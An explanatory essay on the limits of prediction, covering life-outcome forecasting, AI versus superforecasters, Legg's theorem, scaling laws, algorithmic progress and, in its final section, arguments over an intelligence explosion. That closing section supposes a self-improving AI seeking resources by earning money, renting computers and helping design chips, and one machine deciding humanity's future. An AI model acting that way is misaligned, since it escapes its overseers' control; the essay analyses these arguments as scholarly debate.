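No known equations describe people's lives, so forecasters have to learn any patterns from data. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the largest test of this kind, the Fragile Families Challenge. The organisers gave 160 teams data from a study that had followed thousands of children born around 2000 in large American cities. The data ran from birth to age 9, and the teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and eviction.

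The best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark, a regression on four variables such as the mother's education. For grades, the teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each child, and the best score was an R² of 0.19. This means the squared error was 19% lower than it would have been if every child had been predicted to get the average grade. The typical error was only 10% smaller. If grades followed a bell curve, the predictions would provide about 0.15 bits of information per child.

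Errors depended strongly on which family the teams were predicting and only weakly on the technique they used. This could mean that the inputs limited accuracy, or that the teams all missed the same patterns because they learned from the same small group of children (2,121 for grades).

*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) divides the average squared error of predictions into two parts. Irreducible error comes from differences in grades among children whose recorded data are identical. Learning error comes from the gap between the prediction and those children's average grade. Suppose half of the children with a given record get a grade of 2 and half get 4. The best prediction is 3, which has an average squared error of 1, all of it irreducible. An algorithm that predicts 2.5 has an average squared error of 1.25,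 so its learning error is 0.25.

Nobody can do this calculation directly for the Challenge, because with 12,942 answers per child, practically no two children have the same record. Lundberg and colleagues instead interviewed 40 of the families, many of whose children had earned much higher or lower grades, on a scale from 1 to 4, than the winning algorithm predicted.

| Child | Predicted grade | Actual grade | What the data missed |
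|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He took online classes in the basement that term and often played video games |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour got her ready for school, and her grandparents gave the family a home |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | She and her mother fought, and her mother sometimes threw her out |

Charles moved to the basement after data collection ended, so no survey at age 9 could have recorded it. The survey could have recorded Lola's neighbour but did not. When asked how close she felt to her mother, Hennessey chose the lowest of four answers, "not very close", which put her in the same category as children with much milder problems.

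These explanations come from families who already knew what had happened. Many children who play video games in a basement do well at school, and the interviews can't show how much better an algorithm's predictions would have been with data about the basement. Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of extra questions that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions.

They also explain why learning error is probably large. Even if an expert cut the 12,942 pieces of information to the 1,000 most useful and considered only how pairs of them combine, an algorithm would have to estimate 500,500 quantities from data on the 2,121 children. Data on more children would reduce learning error but not irreducible error. More questions per child would reduce irreducible error but could increase learning error. Extra inputs never reduce the information available, but an algorithm with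 too few examples may predict worse when given more inputs.

### World events

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argued that human forecasters are already close to the irreducible error.

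The usual human standard is superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with them on ForecastBench, a continually updated set of questions about the future. In an early comparison, its *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5 (lower is better). By July 2026 the gap had almost closed, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. If the best system, from the company Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time.

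Epoch AI says that ForecastBench now uses an index on which an uninformed guess scores 50% and perfect forecasts score 100%. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* reports that in July superforecasters scored 69.3 and the company's own model placed fourth with 67.7.

This comparison has problems. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. *The copier line* calculates that half of the human score is based on just 57 questions, taken from prediction markets and similar platforms. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

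AI systems may also be copying other forecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. A system that repeats the market price can be as accurate as the people who set it without using any other information about the event. The market price is an excellent input, so the system's score doesn't show what its algorithm added.

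The forecasting platform Metaculus makes a more direct comparison, because its bots and its team of ten professional forecasters (the Pros) answer the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the Pros answered 99 of the bots' 297 questions, including how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average score per question of a team of the best ten bots, where zero would mean that the bot team and the Pros did equally well.

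| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer difference is far too small to show that the Pros were better, but four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot. In the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to both people and bots, a bot was in first place and AI systems held five of the top ten places on 20 August 2026, before the contest ended (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

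Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore held so far on the Metaculus questions, but only narrowly. The near-equal scores could mean that people and machines have both reached the limit, or that the limit is much higher and machines are about to pass people. We can't tell which from the scores, because they compare the two teams with each other and not with the best possible forecast.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks there is probably room for improvement in forecasting. The blog's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for films. These percentages refer to the root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error), which can make large differences in skill look small, so they don't necessarily show that the simple models were already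 near the limit.

Suppose the home team has a 70% chance of winning in half of all matches and a 30% chance in the other half. A forecaster who always says 50% has a root mean squared error of 0.5. A forecaster who knows the true chance for each match has an error of 0.458, only 8% lower. Yet her forecasts contain 0.12 bits more information per match, enough to double her money about every eight or nine matches if she could bet at even odds.

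Forecasters also appear to remain well short of the limit on some subjects. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that both have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI did solve one, giving that forecast a log score of 4.3 bits. A single surprise proves little, since events with a 5% chance do happen. But irreducible uncertainty does not explain errors that keep going in the same direction, because a forecaster who noticed the pattern could correct for it.

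In a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year before Alexander wrote, AI systems also did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. An example of a conditional question is how one party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. The systems seemed not to fully understand such questions, which would be a limit in their method.

### Why scores don't identify the limit

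A forecaster's long-run average log score sets an upper limit on the irreducible uncertainty, because nobody can average below the entropy in the long run. If someone using the gardener's inputs averages 0.6 bits a day when predicting rain, at most 0.6 bits a day are irreducible given those inputs. No score sets a lower limit, because even if many forecasters do no better than 0.6, another may find a pattern they all missed.

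Random-looking digits produced by computers are an extreme example. A computer often generates them by running a short program that starts from a secret number called a seed. The first thousand binary digits usually contain enough information to identify the seed and predict the rest, but for a good generator, no published method can do this in a practical amount of time. Every forecaster who uses the published methods will average about 1 bit per digit, the same as for a fair coin. The limit comes entirely from the methods, but the forecasters' scores can't distinguish it from real randomness in the digits.

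*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024) makes a similar objection to calling errors "irreducible". Lundberg and colleagues use the word for the uncertainty left by a particular dataset, which a new survey question could reduce. Yan and Rahal reserve it for randomness that would remain even with perfect measurement of everything and the ideal model. They argue that nobody can know how much of this randomness there is or how close current predictions have come to that limit. If a father died suddenly from a heart condition that a scan could have found years earlier, the failure to predict his death came from incomplete measurement.

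Yan and Rahal also separate errors in measuring the outcome from errors in measuring the inputs. The Challenge used grades that the children reported themselves. An algorithm that predicted every child's true grade would still have been scored as wrong whenever a child misremembered or exaggerated, and better information about the child's early life would not necessarily have fixed that.

Changing only the algorithm or only the inputs is more informative than comparing scores. If a new algorithm does better with the same inputs, the old one had not reached the limit they set. The old measurements were missing something if adding new inputs improves predictions. For example, *Large language models predict cognition and education* used language models to analyse essays written in childhood by people born in Britain in 1958. The essays predicted cognitive ability and education about as well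 as genetic data or expert assessments did, or better. A failed attempt to improve a forecast proves much less than a successful one, because the right measurement or method may not have been tried.

To measure a limit in the world, someone would have to run the same situation many times from exactly the same start, which is possible in a simulation but not in a real election. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game repeatedly to see how often each outcome follows, or change one decision to see what difference it makes. If a war breaks out in 300 of 1,000 replays, the best forecast from that saved position is about 30%, and its average log score is 0.88 bits. Any excess over 0.88 bits comes from the forecaster's inputs or method.

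## Whether algorithms or computing power set the degree of intelligence

A forecaster with the right measurements may still predict worse than she could, either because her procedure is poor or because it needs more calculations than she can carry out. The claim about algorithms is that only the quality of the procedure matters. Kubryak, Kovalchuk and Bagdasaryan (2022), in *Assessment of cognitive characteristics in intelligent systems and predictive ability*, call it futile to judge intellect by computing power alone "if predictive ability is ignored". That is true under the predictive definition, because a fast computer that predicts nothing has no intelligence. But extra computing power might still improve predictions, and they do not test whether it does.

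"A better algorithm" can also mean several things. Suppose a harbour master predicts the height of the tide with a rule that covers only the Moon's pull. If she adds the Sun's pull, the new rule accounts for more of what moves the tide, and it will predict better than the old one even if both run on an infinitely fast computer. If she keeps the old rule but finds a shortcut through the arithmetic, her forecasts will be the same but take fewer steps, so she can finish them before the tide comes in. She might also find a way to work out the rule from one year of records instead of ten. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, gives this ability to learn from less data as one definition of intelligence, and doubts that AI developers have made much progress on it.

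More compute can obviously replace a shortcut. Whether it can replace structure or data is harder to settle.

### Why a powerful predictor can't be simple

Shane Legg's 2006 theorem, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, is the best theoretical support for the claim that algorithms set the degree of intelligence. It allows a predictor unlimited compute, storage and data, so any remaining limit must come from the predictor itself. A predictor is a program that reads the beginning of a binary sequence and predicts the next digit. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence or predictor is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it.

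1. Take any predictor p. Write a second program that runs p before each digit and prints the opposite of p's prediction.
2. Predictor p is wrong about every digit of this contrary sequence, so it never learns it.
3. The second program consists of p and a few fixed instructions. The complexity of the contrary sequence is therefore at most that of p plus a small constant, c.
4. Now suppose that p can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits. It can't learn the contrary sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity above n.
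5. The complexity of p plus c is therefore more than n, so p itself has a complexity of at least about n.

A predictor that can learn every sequence generated by a program of up to a million bits must itself contain about a million bits, however fast the computer. Making random guesses doesn't remove this limit, because another program can print whichever digit the predictor is less likely to predict.

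The theorem covers only predictors that have to learn every sequence up to some complexity. A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. For instance, one that always predicts 0 will eventually be right about any sequence that ends in unbroken zeros, even if the sequence begins with a million random digits. The weather isn't constructed to make predictors fail, so a fairly simple program might predict it well. Complexity also doesn't guarantee good predictions, since attaching a million random digits to a bad predictor makes it complex without improving it.

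A trained network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, count towards its complexity. The code for a language model may be only a few thousand lines long, but 70 billion weights of 16 bits each take up 1.1 trillion bits. Most of the algorithm, in the sense used in Legg's theorem, is therefore what people would ordinarily call knowledge, which the model acquired from data using compute. Someone who cites the theorem to show that clever design matters more than compute is using "algorithm" in a different sense from Legg's.

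### The price of trying every program

The main theoretical argument for computing power is brute-force search. A short program can try all other programs in order of length, discard those that contradict the data, and predict with the first one left. Given enough time, it will find any good predictor, and its programmer doesn't need to know anything about the subject.

The search program is short, but it doesn't contradict Legg's theorem, because it can't learn every sequence. Some of the programs it tries will run forever without printing another digit, so it has to stop each one after a certain number of steps. It can therefore learn only the sequences that some program prints within that limit. Its own contrary sequence takes longer, because producing each digit requires running the entire search.

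Legg describes a search that needs no such allowance. His predictor has a built-in count of the programs of up to n bits that print forever. It runs all programs of up to n bits until that many have produced the next digit, and ignores the rest. Storing the count takes about n bits, which makes the predictor as complex as the theorem requires. No general procedure can calculate the count, so extra compute can't replace those bits.

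The search would also be impossibly slow. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, programs of 1,000 bits. A computer that had tried a billion billion programs every second since the Big Bang would by now have finished only the programs of up to 117 bits, about as long as fifteen typed characters. Doubling its speed would add one bit, so reaching 1,000 bits would take 883 doublings.

AI developers use a far better search than trying every setting. They start with random weights, then repeatedly change every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the log score. By a common rule of thumb, this takes about six calculations per weight for each token of training text. A model with a billion weights and 20 billion tokens would need about 10²⁰ calculations, a modest amount by current standards. Trying every setting of a billion 16-bit weights would take 2 to the power of 16 billion attempts. Training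 isn't guaranteed to find the best setting, but it finds good ones that no feasible amount of compute could find by brute force.

The claim about algorithms is right when the comparison is with brute force. But nobody builds AI by brute force, so the practical question is how much compute matters among systems that already use a good search method.

### What a mind with limited compute can learn

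The data processing inequality limits what any algorithm can extract from its inputs, but it doesn't account for how much computation that takes. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* with AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games. Its weights take up megabytes, but the rules of chess and the training method are short, so by Kolmogorov's measure the trained program contains almost no information beyond them.

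Finzi and colleagues therefore propose a measure that depends on the observer's compute. They set a time limit and consider every program that can calculate probabilities for the data within that limit. They choose the program with the lowest sum of its length in bits and its expected log score on the data. Its length is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure that an observer with that much compute can learn. The program's expected log score is the data's time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that observer.

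A good random-number generator can produce a million binary digits from a 256-bit seed. For an observer with unlimited compute, the digits contain only 256 bits of uncertainty. For an observer with a realistic time limit, the digits have a time-bounded entropy of nearly a million bits and an epiplexity close to zero. Finzi and colleagues prove this under the standard cryptographic assumption that such generators exist.

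They also tested language models on rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. A fixed rule updates every cell based on its own state and the states of its two neighbours. The models received the starting row and had to predict the row after 48 updates.

| Rule | How training went | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The model learned the pattern quickly | Low | Low |
| 30 | The model made no progress | High | Low |
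| 54 | The model kept improving with more compute | Medium | High |

The starting row determines the final row under all three rules, so the inputs leave no uncertainty. The models' trouble with rule 30 came entirely from their method. Finzi and colleagues say its results are intractable to predict with limited computation, but a program that applied the rule would need only 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates, which any phone could do in an instant. In this case, a better algorithm would have helped far more than more computing power.

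A chess experiment shows that computing power affects how much a model learns from its data. Researchers trained models on the same games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and one with them after it. Both formats contain the same total information, but the second is harder because the model has to work out how the pieces could have reached that position. With little computing power, the models learned about the same amount from both formats. With more, the second was still harder to predict, but they learned more structure from it.

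None of this violates the data processing inequality, because compute adds no information about the world, though it can make information already in the inputs usable. Epiplexity is still hard to measure, since one of the two methods for estimating it typically gives a figure several times that of the other. A high value doesn't guarantee that the structure will be useful for any particular task.

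### Modern chess programs on old computers

Because the rules of chess supply all the inputs, any improvement in play has to come from algorithms or compute. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, was a supercomputer. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) estimates that the modern program Stockfish, running on a home computer from 1994, would play as well as Deep Blue. A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, gives ratings for Stockfish 8 on different machines.

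| Computer | Approximate rating of Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|
| Modern tournament machine | 3,400 |
| Pentium II, typical of 1997 | 3,000 |
| 486, available in 1994 | Kasparov's level |

These estimates imply that better algorithms reduced the compute needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. But the same program loses 400 rating points on the older Pentium. Under the rating formula, a player with a 400-point advantage scores about 91% of the available game points. If playing strength measures intelligence at chess, the same algorithm can be much more intelligent on faster hardware.

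The comparison also leaves out the compute used to find the algorithm. Stockfish's developers test proposed changes by running enormous numbers of games on volunteers' computers. A 1994 computer could have run the finished program, but probably nobody in 1994 had enough computing power for the testing that produced it.

*Measuring hardware overhang* adds that chess programs based on neural networks adapt less well to slow hardware than older designs do. So a program that wins on a modern machine might lose to an older design when both run on a 486. If so, which algorithm is better depends on how much compute is available.

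### How language models improve with compute

Researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, to the log scores of language models. The best known comes from a 2022 study in which Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, then a large one called Chinchilla. It divides the average log score L into three parts:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The size term, A/N^α, shrinks as N grows, and the data term, B/D^β, shrinks as D grows. E stays the same however large N and D become.

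Hoffmann and colleagues' published figures were wrong, partly because their fitting software stopped too early and partly because they rounded the results too much. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the results from a published chart and obtained

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

These values use natural logarithms, so dividing them by 0.693 converts them to bits. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The table shows the corrected formula's results for Chinchilla and for models with more compute, with the increase divided equally between extra size and extra data.

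| Training compute | Irreducible part (bits per token) | Size part | Data part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 2.62 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 2.85 |
| 10 times as much | 2.62 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 2.77 |
| 100 times as much | 2.62 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.72 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the avoidable log score without any change to the algorithm. This is direct evidence against the claim that algorithms, rather than compute, set the degree of intelligence.

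Compute can't replace data, though. With 5 billion training tokens, the smallest amount in the original experiments, the data part would be 0.85 bits however large the model. Only more text, or an algorithm that learns more from the same text, could reduce it. Such algorithms probably exist, since children learn to speak well from far fewer than 5 billion words. But children also see, touch and experiment, and they inherit the results of evolution, so they have inputs that the model lacks.

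Other kinds of model may be able to reduce the "irreducible" part, and its size is uncertain even for these models. Besiroglu and colleagues' correction raised the estimate by 0.18 bits, almost as much as the 0.23 bits by which Chinchilla could still have improved, according to the formula.

Extrapolating such formulas is risky as well. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) took four published sets of results and searched for other curves that fitted them at least as well as the standard method's curve. It then extended these curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. Their estimates of how much compute a model would need to reach a given log score differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Choosing a different formula can also change the forecast. On one set of models, the formula in *Skaling* (2026), which lets size and data interact, had about a third of the standard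 formula's error when predicting larger models.

### How much progress came from algorithms

Researchers compare algorithms with compute by measuring both in the same unit. If a new method needs only a tenth of the compute an old one needs to reach the same performance, its compute-equivalent gain is 10. Anson Ho and colleagues used this approach with historical records in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given performance every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3), which is a gain of about 2.7-fold per year.

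Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated where such gains came from. They took a small Transformer, the design behind current language models, and removed its improvements one at a time. Most had reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the tested changes made since the LSTM, an older design that reads text in order and keeps a running summary, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. This is less than the 21.7 found by multiplying the separate savings, because some of the improvements overlap.

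This was far smaller than the factor of 22,000 that Ho and colleagues' rate implies for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues attribute much of the gap to scale. They trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending these trends to 2023 compute budgets, about 1.3 × 10²² calculations, gives the following gains.

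| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352 |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 |
| All other changes | 2.6 |
| Total | 3,360 |

The first two changes depend on scale and account for 88% of the total gain, measured logarithmically. With only 10¹⁶ calculations, the total gain might be about 20. Most of the gain from better algorithms was therefore available only to people with a lot of compute.

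The figure of 3,360 deserves little trust, because the largest LSTMs in the experiments used roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute in the extrapolation. Mlodozeniec and Frei found large disagreements when they extended curves only 300-fold. Gundlach and colleagues fitted a simpler curve, which leaves less room for ambiguity only because they assumed a value for the irreducible part. The finding that the advantage grows with scale is more reliable, because it appeared in the experiments themselves.

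When an algorithm's advantage grows with compute, the measured pace of progress also depends on which algorithm it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers that use only part of the network for each token and get more compute every year. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so that comparison shows no progress.

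Newer estimates are higher but no more certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the annual gain within two families of Meta's LLaMA models at four to five times, assuming that gains don't depend on scale. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. He also accepts the criticism that his 2024 estimate assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Without that assumption, the growth rate might be as little as a ninth of what he calculated.

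Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the compute used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Given this growth and Ho's best guess, compute would account for about 41% of recent progress on a logarithmic scale. At the ends of his range, the figure would be 29% or 70%. These figures may understate compute's share, since some of the measured gains from algorithms appear only because compute grew.

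Ho's estimate also includes better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), written for Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel and his colleague Han tried to separate the effect of better data from that of better models. They chose a public model design and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models using different combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and better model designs gave 3.7.

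Part of the gain came from better algorithms, because most of the collections are selections from the same archive of web pages, and choosing the useful pages is itself a procedure for turning inputs into predictions. By the data processing inequality, throwing pages away can't add information, so any benefit from filtering shows that the earlier method was using the archive badly. Some of the gain came from new inputs, because the 2019 collection held only about 9 billion tokens, all from pages that Reddit users had linked to. The experiment doesn't show how the factor of 12 divides between algorithms and new inputs.

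Patel and Han used small models, which benefit most from careful selection. They also think new designs were valuable mainly for preventing failures that occur only in very large training runs, which made those runs possible. Measuring efficiency on small models misses this benefit.

### The bitter lesson

In 2019 the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that AI methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject tend to help at first, but general methods that can use growing compute overtake them. He called this the bitter lesson of 70 years of AI research. The two general methods he named were search and learning, and his examples included chess, Go and speech recognition. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, similarly describes the success of larger models as "the triumph of compute over elegance".

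In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton argues for search and learning, which are themselves algorithms, over structure that people put in by hand. His argument therefore doesn't show that algorithms are unimportant, though people often quote it that way. It also doesn't apply to the structure that a network acquires in training. The Transformer is a good example of the kind of algorithm he prefers, since its advantage over the LSTM grows with compute.

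The lesson also depends on compute continuing to grow. If compute is small and fixed, built-in knowledge may remain the better choice, as it seems to be for chess programs on old computers. The same might be true of animals. A tick has a tiny nervous system, but its inherited response to butyric acid lets it find mammals without learning.

### When the axioms supply all the inputs

Mathematics, like chess, requires no more data about the world. Every theorem follows from the axioms mathematicians have agreed on, so a mind with unlimited compute could give each provable statement a probability of 100% and score zero bits. Mathematicians spend decades unsure whether a conjecture is true only because their methods and compute are limited. Finzi and colleagues list reasoning from axioms among the ways of gaining knowledge that the classical measures of information can't describe.

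An AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Erdős in May 2026, and AI solved a Millennium Problem later that year. Neither result needed new measurements, so the progress had to come from algorithms and compute.

Centuries of mathematical writing are arguably also an input, since the disproof of Erdős's conjecture drew on them. But this literature serves as a store of past computation. A published proof saves a limited mind the work of finding it again, whereas a mind with unlimited computing power could derive everything in it from the axioms.

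Computing power alone could not have produced these results. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, so in principle it could try every string of symbols until one passed. But with 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of length 1,000, and proofs of hard theorems are usually much longer. That is too many to try, so a system needs a way to choose promising steps.

Better algorithms can also work by using more compute. Since 2024, developers have used a new training method to produce "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. The method helps partly because it lets a model use more compute on a hard question. Ho estimates that the early reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests by roughly as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have achieved. Gundlach and colleagues note that running them costs substantially more.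 Epoch AI's index of the best models' abilities has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training.

The proofs alone can't show how much algorithms and compute each contributed, since both had improved. Measuring that would require changing one while holding the other fixed.

### Changing one at a time

Davidson (2026) describes such a test with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, as part of an argument about self-improving AI. A company trains a model in 2025 with 10²⁵ calculations. In 2026 it trains a better one with new algorithms and 3 × 10²⁵ calculations. Matching the new model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ calculations, so the company might credit its new algorithms with reducing the calculations needed by a factor of about 3.3.

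But some of that gain may appear only at the larger scale. Davidson would also train a model with the 2026 algorithms and the 2025 budget. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ calculations to match it, the gain at a fixed budget is only a factor of 2.5.

The total improvement in this example is a factor of 10. The new algorithms alone contribute a factor of 2.5 and the extra compute alone contributes a factor of 3, for a combined factor of 7.5. The remaining factor of 1.33 appears only when the company has both. Davidson thinks this shared part is small when companies compare models a few months apart. Over longer periods it could be very large. If Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation is right, the algorithms developed since 2012 are worth a factor of about 20 on a small compute budget and 3,360 on a large one. A factor of about 170 would then depend on having both better algorithms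 and more compute.

The words "rather than compute" are therefore wrong. Stockfish plays better on a faster machine, and a language model of unchanged design predicts better when it has more weights and more training text. The rest of the claim is well supported. With the same inputs and compute, predictors can differ enormously because of their algorithms, and brute force could never make up the difference between a good search method and none. But ranking two algorithms requires stating how much compute they will have, because the one that is better with little compute may be worse with more.

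## What this means for claims about superintelligence

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer machine, and so on. He predicted an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Bostrom built on this idea in his 2014 book, warning that one machine might improve itself so quickly that it could decide humanity's future. Benthall used the link between intelligence and prediction to argue that such an explosion is unlikely.

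### Benthall's argument

1. Intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Both terms are Bostrom's. Optimisation power is the effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement.
2. A system that works on itself contributes more optimisation power as it becomes more intelligent. If recalcitrance stays low, its intelligence will therefore grow faster and faster.
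3. Part of becoming more intelligent about any subject is making better predictions about it.
4. A predictor can improve only in its accuracy of calculation, its speed, its prior (what it assumed before seeing any data) or its data.
5. Perfect calculation is the ceiling on accuracy, and hardware sets the ceiling on speed. A system also has no intelligent way to change its prior, because anything it learns from evidence counts as data.
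6. Better data and faster hardware have to come from outside the system, and they may become harder to get as it improves.

Benthall concludes that a system could not cause an intelligence explosion just by rewriting its own algorithm. He admits that the argument is not decisive, but says that if it is right, the people who regulate computing hardware and data storage may matter more to the future of AI than the people who design algorithms.

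### Exponential and linear growth

Benthall writes optimisation power as αI + β, where I is the system's intelligence, αI is its own contribution and β is outside help, such as a team of researchers. If recalcitrance is a constant k, then

dI/dt = (αI + β)/k, which gives I(t) = (I₀ + β/α)e^(αt/k) − β/α,

where I₀ is the starting intelligence. This is exponential growth. Benthall's alternative is that recalcitrance rises with intelligence, because a system makes the easy improvements first. If recalcitrance is cI + d, then

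dI/dt = (αI + β)/(cI + d).

As I becomes large, β and d stop mattering and the rate settles at α/c. Intelligence then rises by the same amount each year, which is linear growth. The exact solution gives the time taken to reach any level of intelligence:

t = (c/α)(I − I₀) + ((αd − βc)/α²) ln((αI + β)/(αI₀ + β)).

For example, let α, β and the starting intelligence all be 1, and let recalcitrance start at 10. Recalcitrance either stays at 10 or rises with intelligence, I, as 2I + 8.

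| Years | Intelligence if recalcitrance is constant | Intelligence if recalcitrance rises |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 13.8 | 6.9 |
| 50 | 296 | 19 |
| 100 | 44,052 | 42 |

The two curves are close for the first ten years and differ a thousandfold after a century. If recalcitrance instead rose with the square root of intelligence, intelligence would eventually grow as the square of time. If recalcitrance were inversely proportional to intelligence, intelligence in the equation would become infinite after a finite time.

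These equations need a scale on which "twice as much intelligence" has a meaning, and no measure of intelligence provides one that is independent of its designer's choices. Replacing I with its logarithm would turn exponential growth into linear growth without changing the machine. The log score doesn't solve this problem, because on a fixed set of questions with fixed inputs, no predictor's average score can fall below the irreducible uncertainty. A predictor's improvement in bits must therefore level off, however low recalcitrance is. An explosion would have to be growth in something else, such as speed or the range of questions a system can answer.

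### Testing the premises

A limit on performance constrains a system only when the system is close to it. No computer can calculate perfectly over every hypothesis, so real systems can keep improving their approximations. Chess also has a limit, perfect play, but the best programs are rated hundreds of points above the best humans.

The ceiling on speed may also be very high. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, notes that nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. He estimates that physics would allow a mind to think a million times as fast as a human brain, completing a year's thinking in about half a minute.

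Benthall is right that a system can't improve its prior without evidence, but what it learns from one problem can become its prior for the next. Suppose a mint makes two kinds of bent coin in equal numbers, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. A new coin lands heads once. A newcomer who considers every bias equally likely will give the next toss a 67% chance of heads. Someone who has tested hundreds of the mint's coins will correctly say 82%. On such tosses, the experienced tester's log loss will average 0.68 bits, compared with 0.76 for the newcomer. People also learn this way. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, cites a study in which children who already played one instrument learned another faster, partly because they could read music.

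Benthall could count this experience as data, but then his argument depends on how hard data are to get, which he lists as unknown. A system with access to the world could run experiments, earn money to rent computers or help to design chips. Benthall mentions that Bostrom expects such a system to seek resources. Benthall has therefore ruled out an explosion only in a system cut off from its surroundings, which is not the kind that worried Bostrom.

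Yudkowsky makes a similar objection to a definition by Matt Mahoney, under which a program improves itself only if its Kolmogorov complexity increases. In an isolated program, this complexity can grow no faster than the logarithm of running time. Yudkowsky accepts the proof of this limit but replies that a machine doesn't need to improve in this sense, or in isolation, to invent powerful technology.

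A system may not need new data. Sotala describes how chess students cover up a grandmaster's next move, predict it and then look. An AI system could test its predictions about people the same way on recorded conversations. Sotala thinks a system could master mathematics and software security mostly from existing material, but would probably need new experiments in physics. Records of past observations often can't show what would happen if somebody intervened.

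A system also doesn't need perfect predictions to beat its rivals. Suppose one player has a 55% chance of winning each round of a game. Knowing this hardly improves a forecast of any single round, but that player has an 84% chance of winning most of 101 rounds and a 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,001. An advantage this small helps much less in a conflict that happens only once.

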